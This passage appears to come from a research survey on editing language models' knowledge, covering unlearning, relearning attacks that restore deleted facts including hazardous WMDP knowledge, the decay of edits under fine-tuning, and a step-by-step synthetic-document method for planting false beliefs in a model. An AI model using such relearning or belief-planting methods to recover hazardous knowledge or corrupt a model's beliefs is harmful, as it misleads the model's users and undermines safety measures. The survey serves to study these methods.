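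They fine-tuned only the chosen parts. To delete a fact, they raised log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. The derivative of this quantity with respect to the answer's logit is −p, so the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely, unlike in gradient ascent.

The table shows the results of deleting the sport of every basketball player. Multiple-choice accuracy is measured on the deleted facts, so a lower score is better. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

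| Parts trained | Deleted facts, original prompt | Facts to keep | Deleted facts, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching appeared to remove the facts completely when the model was tested on the original prompt, but the model still chose the right sport on about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs worked far better, but training the whole model came fairly close to the same result. The questions offered four sports, so a model that knew nothing about the players would score about 25%. A score of 11% is below chance, which may mean that the model had learned to avoid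 "basketball" rather than lost the fact.

Guo and colleagues also overwrote facts by assigning a different sport to 16 or 64 athletes. In multiple-choice tests, the models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any other version. In a relearning test, the researchers then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes. This recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge about the other half when they had used causal tracing to choose which parts to edit, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup MLPs.

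The probe results suggest why. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The edits had trained later parts of the network to give a different answer, but the early layers still supplied the original sport.

The advantage of the lookup MLPs was clearer in some cases than in others. In the relearning test, training the whole model or randomly chosen parts of it was competitive with training the lookup MLPs. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7% of the original answers, so relearning could not show which locations were better. In Gemma 2 9B, causal tracing also selected some of the lookup layers.

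Even so, when Guo and colleagues used fine-tuning for both deleting and overwriting, both worked best in the lookup MLPs. This is better evidence that the two operations work best in the same place than Hase and colleagues' percentages are, because Guo and colleagues compared particular parts of the model. They did not test strengthening.

### How a successful edit changes the answer

An edit can change weights in one layer and have most of its effect in another. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, traced this in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B after edits by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE, the method that puts examples in the prompt. For each attention or MLP part, they calculated its contribution to an answer y:

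C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the part adds its output c. They computed each probability by converting the residual stream at that point directly into a prediction, skipping the later layers. They compared the contributions before and after editing, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

ROME changed an MLP in layer 17 of GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of Llama 2, but attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the support for the new answer. MLPs added very little direct support in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers both lowered the old answer's probability. The other three editing methods produced similar patterns.

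This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, because an edited MLP can supply new information that attention then copies. The formula leaves out this contribution from the MLP because it measures only each part's direct effect on the prediction.

Raising the probability of the new answer, Italy, lowers that of the old answer, France, so some of the apparent suppression of France may be a side effect of promoting Italy. The fall in the old answer and the rise in the new one therefore may not be a separate deletion and insertion happening in partly different places.

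Cao and colleagues also tried changing the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. Across 120 facts, adjusting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer 98% of the time, compared with 3% for the MLP outputs in the same layers. This shows that attention is a good place to redirect an answer, though attention weights may not be the best place to store a new fact.

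The study covers only overwriting, one fact at a time. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest analysis of deleting, but it looked at weights instead of contributions to the answer. In two open models, it found hundreds of "concept vectors", weight vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge.

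Hong and colleagues' result suggests that common deletion methods often change parts of the network other than those that store the content. It doesn't show whether deletion lowers an answer's probability through the same layers as overwriting. To find out, researchers would have to delete, strengthen and overwrite the same facts and measure each part's contribution after each operation.

### When a model stores a fact more than once

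Some models seem to store the same fact in several places, which makes deleting harder than strengthening. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, give an example with ten knowledge neurons for one fact. Switching off only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect on the answer, but switching off all five sharply lowers the probability of the right answer.

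Chen and colleagues call these degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a biological term for different structures that can do the same job. Each set can also help store other facts, so deleting every copy of one fact could damage several others.

With n neurons there are about 2ⁿ possible sets to test, so Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs. They switched off each knowledge neuron alone, kept those that made little difference, and then switched these off two at a time. They found pairs that mattered only together in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, but also in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so storing each fact once per language can't fully explain these pairs.

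Two years later, in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2025), the same team allowed larger sets. They grouped the knowledge neurons by the strength of the weights between them and kept the groups that could each produce the right answer alone. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the right answer's probability generally fell by less than 20% as long as at least one group remained active. Switching off the last group as well brought the total drop to about 40–60%.

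Part of this pattern arises because the researchers kept only groups that could express the fact on their own. The remaining probability also suggests they had not found everything that supports the answer. Niu and colleagues' criticisms of knowledge neurons apply here too. But the consequence for deleting is the same whether the copies are in neurons, attention heads or whole layers.

Suppose copies A and B each add 4 to the score for France as the answer to a question about Paris. Italy, the next-best guess, has a score of 3. The table shows what different changes do.

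| Change | Score for France | Score for Italy | Answer | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | France | A and B |
| Remove A | 4 | 3 | France | B |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 3 | Italy | None |
| Subtract 6 from France in another layer | 2 | 3 | Italy | A and B |
| Add 6 to Italy in another layer | 8 | 9 | Italy | A and B |
| Add 6 to France in another layer | 14 | 3 | France | A and B |

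A developer can strengthen, overwrite or suppress the fact with one change in another layer, but has to edit both copies to remove its content. The example also shows how an overwritten fact can survive an edit, because adding 6 to Italy leaves everything that supports France in place.

Extra copies make removal harder and strengthening easier, because removal has to reach every copy and strengthening only has to reach one. If a method has a 90% chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of reaching both copies when there are two, and a 66% chance of reaching all of them when there are four. With two copies, it has a 99% chance of reaching at least one.

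The 2025 experiments also connect the same neurons to the other operations. Chen and colleagues altered questions by replacing, adding or deleting one element, and kept those that the models then got wrong. Doubling the activity of the degenerate neurons, a form of strengthening, corrected some of the errors. The improvement was about twice as large as when they doubled the activity of other knowledge neurons.

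To test overwriting, they fine-tuned both models on false answers to questions about 2019. About 80% of the degenerate neurons were among those whose weights changed most, compared with 61% of other knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and 52% in Llama 2. In Llama 2, training only the degenerate neurons gave 68% accuracy on the new facts and 63% on older ones, compared with 69% and 36% when training the whole model. The neurons that already stored related facts were therefore a good place to write new ones, though not necessarily the only good place.

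### Deleting facts from a known location

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights hold a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, dealt with this by choosing the weights before the model learned the facts. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and data about 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and randomly chose 5% of the eligible weights for each group. Training on data about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change every weight.

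Both models learned enough of the personal details for the researchers to test deletion. Inserting facts can therefore work even when they have to be stored in random weights across the network.

The researchers then deleted the details with AlphaEdit, MemFlex, which first searches for relevant parts of the model, and SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization. They scored how well each method's changes targeted the weights that held those details. A score of 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means none. For email addresses in the smaller model, all three methods scored close to 0.5. SimNPO scored highest, at 0.515, and the model's outputs suggested that it had deleted the addresses almost as well as a method that was given their location.

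That comparison method was gradient difference, restricted to the weights that held the facts. It scored 0.915 for targeting, as we would expect, since it could change only those weights. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models to answer questions about other people and prompted them up to 200 times for each deleted detail. Models treated with the restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details such as phone numbers they were no more resistant than those treated with SimNPO.

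Targeting the right weights probably helped, but the other methods also used different objectives. Comparing the same gradient difference method with and without the restriction would be a cleaner test. The planted location is also artificial, and facts that a model learns normally may be spread across many more weights.

### Does the best place differ by operation or by method?

The evidence suggests that the best place to change the network depends more on the method and the developer's aim than on the operation. When Guo and colleagues kept the training method nearly the same, the lookup MLPs were the best place for both deleting and overwriting. Changes in many places can alter an answer, but to remove the content, the method has to reach every place that stores it.

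The question is still open for strengthening. Hase and colleagues edited only MLPs, so they could not test whether strengthening works better in attention, as the access-versus-content view suggests. Testing this would mean strengthening the same facts once in attention and once in MLPs, with the same number of trainable weights, and then checking the answers under new wordings and question formats.

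## Whether deleted knowledge comes back after further training

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built two models that started from different weights but gave nearly identical outputs, then retrained both to see how quickly the missing knowledge returned. This experiment, which they call oracle matching, shows that a model's outputs can make knowledge look fully deleted when it has only been suppressed.

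### Oracle matching

The researchers ran the experiment on both language and arithmetic. For language, they trained a 100-million-parameter reference model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to delete. They trained a second model, the oracle, on English alone. For arithmetic, they used 300-million-parameter models. The reference model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

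A perfect deletion would make the reference model behave like the oracle, so the researchers trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs. One student started from the reference model's weights and therefore began with the unwanted knowledge. The other started from random weights. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are:

D = Σₜ p_oracle(t) · log(p_oracle(t) / p_student(t))

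The sum runs over every possible next token t, and D is zero only when each token has the same probability under both models. The students copied the oracle on both the unwanted material and the material to keep, and D fell close to zero on each.

The researchers then retrained both students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each step. The student that started from the reference model's weights relearned quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned slowly, at close to the oracle's speed. This ordering held at every learning rate.

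The students' outputs matched before retraining, so the difference in speed must come from something in their weights that the outputs did not show. The student with random starting weights was also trained to copy the oracle on Korean text, so that training cannot explain why the other student relearned Korean so fast. The remaining explanation is that the reference model's weights still held much of what it had learned about Korean.

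A real developer has no oracle to copy, so ordinary deletion methods use a less exact target. If fine-tuning on even the ideal target only suppresses knowledge, choosing better target answers is unlikely to make it remove that knowledge. However, the experiment tested broad skills in small models, and a single fact may behave differently.

### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. The student learns only from the first model's outputs, and if its weights are random, it starts with no hidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried suppressing the unwanted knowledge first and then distilling the resulting model into a student with random weights.

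In one experiment, unwanted knowledge was suppressed in a model with gradient difference, RMU, or maximum-entropy training, which pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. A second model was then distilled from the suppressed one. With all three methods, the distilled model relearned the knowledge more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the suppressed model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% after maximum-entropy training, so the distilled model had more to copy.

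Filtering the text used for distillation may not stop the student model from learning the unwanted knowledge if the original model's predictions still reveal it. In the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers gives the example of a company with two data centres, one in a secret location. A harmless sentence names only the public location, but the original model gives a high probability to both, so a student that copies those probabilities learns the secret one too. In the same discussion, Fabien Roger doubts that suppressing the knowledge with RMU before distillation makes much difference, because he thinks RMU mostly adds noise to text it detects as harmful and leaves other predictions alone. The researchers had not tested this.

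Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. A cheaper version, UNDO, only partly damages the suppressed model before distillation repairs it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. With the strongest settings, the small models resisted relearning as well as models trained from scratch on filtered data did, and needed 60–80% as much compute. Getting half of that resistance still took about 30% as much compute as training from scratch.

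UNDO worked less well at removing hazardous knowledge, as measured by the WMDP benchmark, from Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained model. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Raising α to 0.6, the value used for the small models, reduced MMLU accuracy from 55% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute these results to too little repair, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was pretrained on.

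These results are evidence against the view that deleting, strengthening and inserting knowledge are the same operation. Fine-tuning can insert a fact without first damaging the rest of the model, but in these experiments robust deletion required damaging much of the model and then repairing it.

### Neurons that hold a fact back

If the knowledge stays in the weights, something must keep it out of the answers. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for neurons that do this. They scored each neuron's influence on the right answer as

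A = h · ∂p/∂h

where h is the neuron's activity and p is the probability of the right answer. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. Removal should shrink the positive scores. Suppression could leave them alone and add negative ones, as in the earlier example where a change in another layer subtracted 6 from the score for France.

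In one study, researchers deleted facts about celebrities from Llama 3.2 3B, using the multiple-choice benchmark FaithUn. After most deletion methods, negative influence had grown much more than positive influence had shrunk. The new inhibiting neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens attend to which. This fits the view that deletion blocks access to the content.

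There was another sign that knowledge survived gradient difference. The researchers converted the vectors in the model's middle and late layers directly into predictions and compared the scores of the right answer and a random wrong one. Without any knowledge of the answer, the right one would score higher half the time, but between layers 18 and 27 it scored higher only about 20% of the time. A model can score the right answer lower this consistently only if it still contains information about which answer is right.

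Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever a negative influence changes, so training has to reduce positive influences instead. The table shows the percentage of deleted facts that Llama answered correctly after it was retrained on either some of the other deleted facts or 1,000 unrelated instructions.

| Deletion method | Retrained on 10% of deleted facts | Retrained on 30% of deleted facts | Retrained on unrelated instructions |
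|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Negative preference optimization | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

The scores all started at zero because the researchers tested only facts that the model had got wrong after deletion. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed again would score about 33%, and scores below that are weak evidence of recovery. Training on unrelated instructions may therefore have recovered nothing in Llama. In Qwen 2.5 3B, however, it raised the score to 63.6% for facts deleted by gradient ascent.

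SSIUU prevented recovery clearly better than gradient difference, the method it builds on, but did not stop it everywhere. On TOFU, the overlap between Llama's replies and the correct answers was 90.4% before deletion. With SSIUU, it fell to 17.8% after deletion and rose to 31.8% after retraining on a tenth of the deleted facts. Gradient difference reached 45.4% after the same retraining.

The influence score is only a linear estimate of what a neuron does. A more direct test would be to switch off the inhibiting neurons and check whether the deleted facts return without retraining.

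### Changes along directions that many facts share

Retraining on some deleted facts restores others, and inhibiting neurons don't by themselves explain why. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that deletion mostly changes features the facts share. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the MLP activity of Llama 3.1 8B. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation between deleted facts, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

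Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor ones. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of a change that T steps of retraining reverse is roughly

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variation along that component and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variation of another. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the larger component, it has reversed only 3% along the smaller one.

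Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the average vector and the dominant components before they calculate the deletion loss, which directs the changes towards the minor components. They test this with the existing method MLP Breaking, which turns the MLP's outputs away from their old directions. They also combine it with CIR, an earlier technique for filtering dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives the percentage accuracy on one-fifth of the deleted facts after the model is retrained on the other four-fifths.

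| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before deletion | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with minor components | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Targeting minor components helped only a little on its own. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which also avoids the dominant components, so its success supports the same explanation. Combining the two methods lowered the MMLU score by at most 1.3 points. The choice of directions mattered, because when the researchers removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered to 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

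The scores for the combined method are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but they do not show that the knowledge was removed. Minor components carry information specific to each fact, and Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining on other facts has little consistent effect on them. A deletion that hid each fact separately along these components would also score well, because the relearning test can miss this kind of suppression.

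### Recovery from harmless text

Deleted knowledge can also return after retraining on data that doesn't contain it, an effect researchers call benign relearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), models retrained on part of the deleted material, with certain keywords left out, produced those keywords again. When the deletion had been light, they did so more than 70% of the time.

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that varies how relevant the retraining text is, found that text close to the deleted subject restored more of the old answers than general text did. This supports the idea that related text reactivates the deleted knowledge, but even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, improved the answers slightly.

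Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so a fixed number of passes through each set gave some models more training steps than others. When the researchers gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

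They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than subject. To test this, they taught Llama 2 7B the TOFU facts and deleted everything about ten of the invented authors. They then asked for the full names of those authors after retraining the model on one of two sets:

- Other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. These included the authors' names.
- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the researchers had not deleted.

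The questions about different authors were worded much more like the test questions, scoring 0.45 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. Retraining on them also restored more of the deleted names under all three deletion methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered no names, even though those names appeared in the training text. Retraining on different authors brought deleted names back within a few steps.

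This seems to happen because deletion mostly suppresses the wording that the answers share. Yoon, Hong and colleagues separated each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As deletion continued, the model's loss rose faster on the template than on the name. Retraining on any answer with that template could then make the template likely again, and the model would go on to produce the name.

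The researchers' remedy is to rephrase the deletion questions in many ways, so that there is no single template to suppress. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rephrased questions, the deleted names did not return when the researchers retrained the model on different authors. The model's average score on the knowledge it was meant to keep was 0.31, compared with 0.16 when they used the original questions. Retraining on some of the deleted names would be a harder test.

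The effect may be unusually strong on TOFU, where questions follow rigid patterns. It also complicates the relearning test, because facts with independent content can still share a template. Deeb and Roger reduce this problem by using plain text for deletion and multiple-choice questions for retraining, but they don't eliminate it, because the retraining and test questions still share a format. Recovery through a shared format is still evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, because a model can't learn a missing name from a template alone.

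### Separate barriers and stronger tests

If deleted facts return together because they share one barrier, several barriers should make recovery harder. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to build several by deleting facts in stages. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, the developer first deletes A while training the model to keep B and C, then deletes A and B while keeping C, and finally deletes all three. Retraining on C should then undo only the barrier from the last stage.

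In a simple classifier with two groups, A and B, retraining on B after ordinary deletion brought accuracy on A back to 93%. After layered deletion, retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to only 30%. Layered deletion did not protect B in the same way, and retraining on A brought accuracy on B back to 96%. The stage that deleted A alone added an extra barrier to recovering A, but a model that recovers A has already overcome the barrier A shares with B.

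The same one-way pattern appeared when Qian and colleagues applied layered RMU to the language model Zephyr 7B on WMDP, MMLU and Years. They then tried a harder test, retraining on plain text instead of multiple-choice questions. With ordinary RMU, this raised accuracy on the other deleted facts by 5% on average. With layered RMU, accuracy rose by 10% when they retrained on groups deleted late and tested on groups deleted early. Some protection remained, but less than in the multiple-choice test.

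Layered deletion is best understood as sturdier suppression, since its design adds barriers and does nothing specific to take out the content. Several other recent methods are harder to classify:

- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. After retraining on a tenth of the deleted data, models deleted in this way reproduced less of the old text under every deletion objective tested. Combined with negative preference optimization, the method stayed close to a model that had never seen the data.
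- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tests an addition to existing deletion methods. It reduced recovery after both targeted and harmless retraining, but recovery still rose as the retraining data included more of the deleted material.
- Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, stop pushing on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. Their method beat most rivals on standard output tests. It freezes the original weights and puts all its changes in small add-on matrices, so switching these off restores the original model.

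BLADE's easy rollback is useful to a developer who may need to reverse a deletion. It also shows that a high score on outputs is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, because the frozen weights still contain all the original model's knowledge.

How well a deletion method holds up also depends on the test. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), deletion reduced a model's score on the target knowledge from 78.90 to zero. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can undo a fragile deletion, did not bring the knowledge back, but retraining raised the score to 78.21.

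### When a gap is easy to fill

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge survived deletion. A model that has lost one piece of a subject still has related knowledge, which may help it learn the missing piece quickly, just as someone who can add will learn multiplication faster than someone who can't count.

The objection is partly right, because in the arithmetic experiment even the oracle, which had never learned to multiply or divide, reached 50% accuracy after the full retraining. Relearning speed or final accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that knowledge survived deletion. The retrained model has to be compared with one that has the same surrounding knowledge but never learned the missing part. In oracle matching, the oracle is that model. It had to learn the same operations as the student built from the reference model, and it learned them more slowly.

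*UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had each deleted one kind of image. It retrained them and compared how much they recovered with the results of the same retraining on an oracle, a model that had never learned the deleted images. For celebrity faces, every model recovered more than the oracle, which points to suppression. For handwritten digits, every model recovered less. This is not clear proof of removal either, since a model that actively blocks the images could also recover less than one that never learned them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a model's internal vectors, as well as its outputs, with those of a model retrained without the deleted data.

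Tests on independent facts also help answer the objection, because a model cannot work out a missing fact of this kind from the other things it knows. In Deeb and Roger's tests, retraining on some dates restored others, so the restored dates must have come from the weights. The sceptic's explanation remains plausible for broad skills such as Korean, where some of what survives may be general preparation for learning a language rather than knowledge of Korean.

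### Relearning as a form of strengthening

These results suggest a link between deleting and strengthening, although none of the experiments was designed to test it. If a deletion only suppressed some facts, their content never left the weights, so a relearning test that restores them is strengthening them. Retraining also improves recall of facts outside the retraining data, similar to how reinforcement learning that improves recall also helps with untrained questions. In both cases, training seems to change something that many facts share.

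The experiment with the invented authors comes closest to connecting deletion with strengthening. Retraining the model on questions about different authors, whose facts it still held, strengthened that existing knowledge and brought back suppressed names.

The resemblance is limited, because retraining on right answers restores most suppressed facts, while similar fine-tuning often does little for facts that a model has never recalled well. A single barrier blocking many facts would explain the difference, since removing it helps them all at once, whereas ordinary failures of recall may have many separate causes. The gains from reinforcement learning also extended to questions about different relations, but the authors' names returned most readily when the retraining questions shared their wording. The two kinds of training may therefore give access to the same stored content in different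 ways.

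## Whether inserted and strengthened knowledge lasts

Deleted facts often return when a developer trains the model further. Further training can also make inserted facts fade, even when it has nothing to do with them.

### Edits fade under unrelated training

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, overwrote 50 facts in GPT-2 XL. They changed one fact at a time with ROME, with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, or with MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. With MEMIT, they changed ten at a time. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, true facts in the same format as the edits, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or instructions paired with answers.

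Wen and Zhang removed every text that contained a content word from the edited prompts or their original answers, to keep contradictions out of this material. The edits still faded, in most cases more than a comparison group of 100 pretrained facts that the edits had not targeted.

Accuracy on the comparison group also fell, from 100% to about 80%, but the drop came during editing, and accuracy stayed near 80% through every kind of later training. Fine-tuning an unedited model gave a similar result. Perhaps a fifth of these facts were easily disturbed by whichever change came first, editing or fine-tuning.

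High initial confidence didn't make the edits last. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer a probability above 99%, while the unedited model had given the right answers in the comparison group only about 41% on average. The probability of an answer just after a change is therefore a poor guide to how long the change will last, just as a low probability after a deletion is a poor guide to whether the fact is gone.

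How much an edit faded also depended on the editing method and the later training. ROME and MEMIT edits faded most under three of the four kinds of training, but ROME edits faded least when the later training used facts in the same format. MALMEN edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts except under that same-format training. So overwriting a fact doesn't by itself determine how much the new one fades. MALMEN edited the last six of the model's 48 layers, while ROME edited an early one, so either the method or the location could explain MALMEN's advantage.

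### How much decays, and in which models

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. On average, full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reduced the success rate of edits by 38.10% of its starting value. LoRA and DoRA, which use less compute and train small add-on matrices, each reduced it by about 29%.

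The results behind these averages vary greatly between models. After full fine-tuning, GPT-J lost only 4.51% of its success rate on average, but Llama 2 7B lost 74.41%. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for 1,000 edits from the question-answering dataset zsRE. The later training was on commonsense reasoning questions.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
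|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

In GPT-J, LoRA damaged the edits and full fine-tuning barely affected them, while in Llama 2 full fine-tuning was far more damaging. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits last better because its MLP matrices are larger, but this is a guess based on very few models.

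How researchers score an edit also matters. zsRE requires the model to produce the new answer, while CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more likely than the old one. When Cheng and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J and then fine-tuned it with LoRA, the success rate fell by about 30 percentage points on zsRE but only about 5 on CounterFact.

AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's, especially in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit writing in directions that existing knowledge barely depends on, which fine-tuning can overwrite without hurting its objective. The argument seems incomplete to me, because if a direction has no effect on the objective, optimizing the objective shouldn't change it.

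The LoRA results are the most informative about what happens to a faded edit. LoRA leaves the model's existing weights as they are and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to some of them. Suppose an edit Δ makes a matrix W return the new value v\* for the key k\*. After LoRA, the output for that key is

(W + Δ + BA)k\* = v\* + BAk\*

LoRA fine-tuning leaves the edited weights unchanged, so removing the adapters restores the edited model exactly. With the adapters on, the new answer can fade because the adapter term BAk\* shifts the edited layer's output, or because other adapters change how later layers read it. An edit that fades this way is still stored but no longer accessible, which is also the result of suppression, even though the fine-tuning didn't target the fact.

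### Freezing the edited layers

Freezing the layers that hold an edit helped it survive later training in Wen and Zhang's tests on GPT-2 XL, as expected if training damages edits by changing those layers. When they fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, edits in layer 1 lasted as well as pretrained facts. When they instead trained five neighbouring layers at a time, edits in layer 10 lasted worst if the five were centred on that layer, and better if they were further away. The position of the trained layers made little difference to pretrained facts, which suggests that the model stores those facts across many layers but the edit mostly in one.

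Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they used AlphaEdit to edit Llama 2. Before fine-tuning, 96% of 100 CounterFact edits worked. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers cut this to 72%, and fine-tuning only the edited layers cut it to 66%. With 1,000 edits, the success rate fell from 100% to 60.3% after fine-tuning the unedited layers and to 57.8% after fine-tuning the edited ones.

The paper also reports that training every layer did less harm than either kind of partial training, leaving 98% of the 100 edits working. That figure is hard to reconcile with its main results for the same model, editing method and dataset, where 48% to 66% of the edits still worked after all-layer training, depending on the type of fine-tuning. The claim that partial training removes more edits than full training is therefore doubtful, but freezing the edited layers clearly did not protect the edits.

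The two results can both be right. An edit works only if later layers read the new value and turn it into an answer, so training those layers can break the edit even if the edited weights don't change. In their most successful setting, Wen and Zhang froze the edited layer and nearly all the later ones. They also made a single edit in a single layer, whereas Cheng and colleagues spread many edits over several layers.

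### Synthetic document finetuning

ROME and its successors write a fact as one short association. Synthetic document finetuning instead imitates the way a model learns facts in pretraining, from many documents that mention the fact in different ways. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used these steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and consequences.
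2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and then think of specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, criticise them and revise them. The researchers made 40,000 per fact, each about 500 tokens long.
4. Put a short marker at the top of each document, and leave the marker out of the training objective. Add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
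5. Train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate. The new fact usually began to show in the model's answers after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more.

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to see what made the method work. It worked much better when the documents were consistent with the description and when they stated the fact directly, but how realistic they were hardly mattered. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false made little difference, except for the most implausible facts.

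Training on conversations that instructed the model to pretend the fact was true did block the insertion. When the researchers removed the instructions, the model answered correctly again, because it had learned to state the fact only when told to pretend.

### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

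| Grade | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the event is too recent |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but not general knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
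| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Plausibility predicted success well. The researchers measured it as the probability that the original model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions, and it accounted for about 60% of the variation on most of their tests. The scores for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret. The researchers picked real events that were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the original model already leaned towards the false version in which they never happened.

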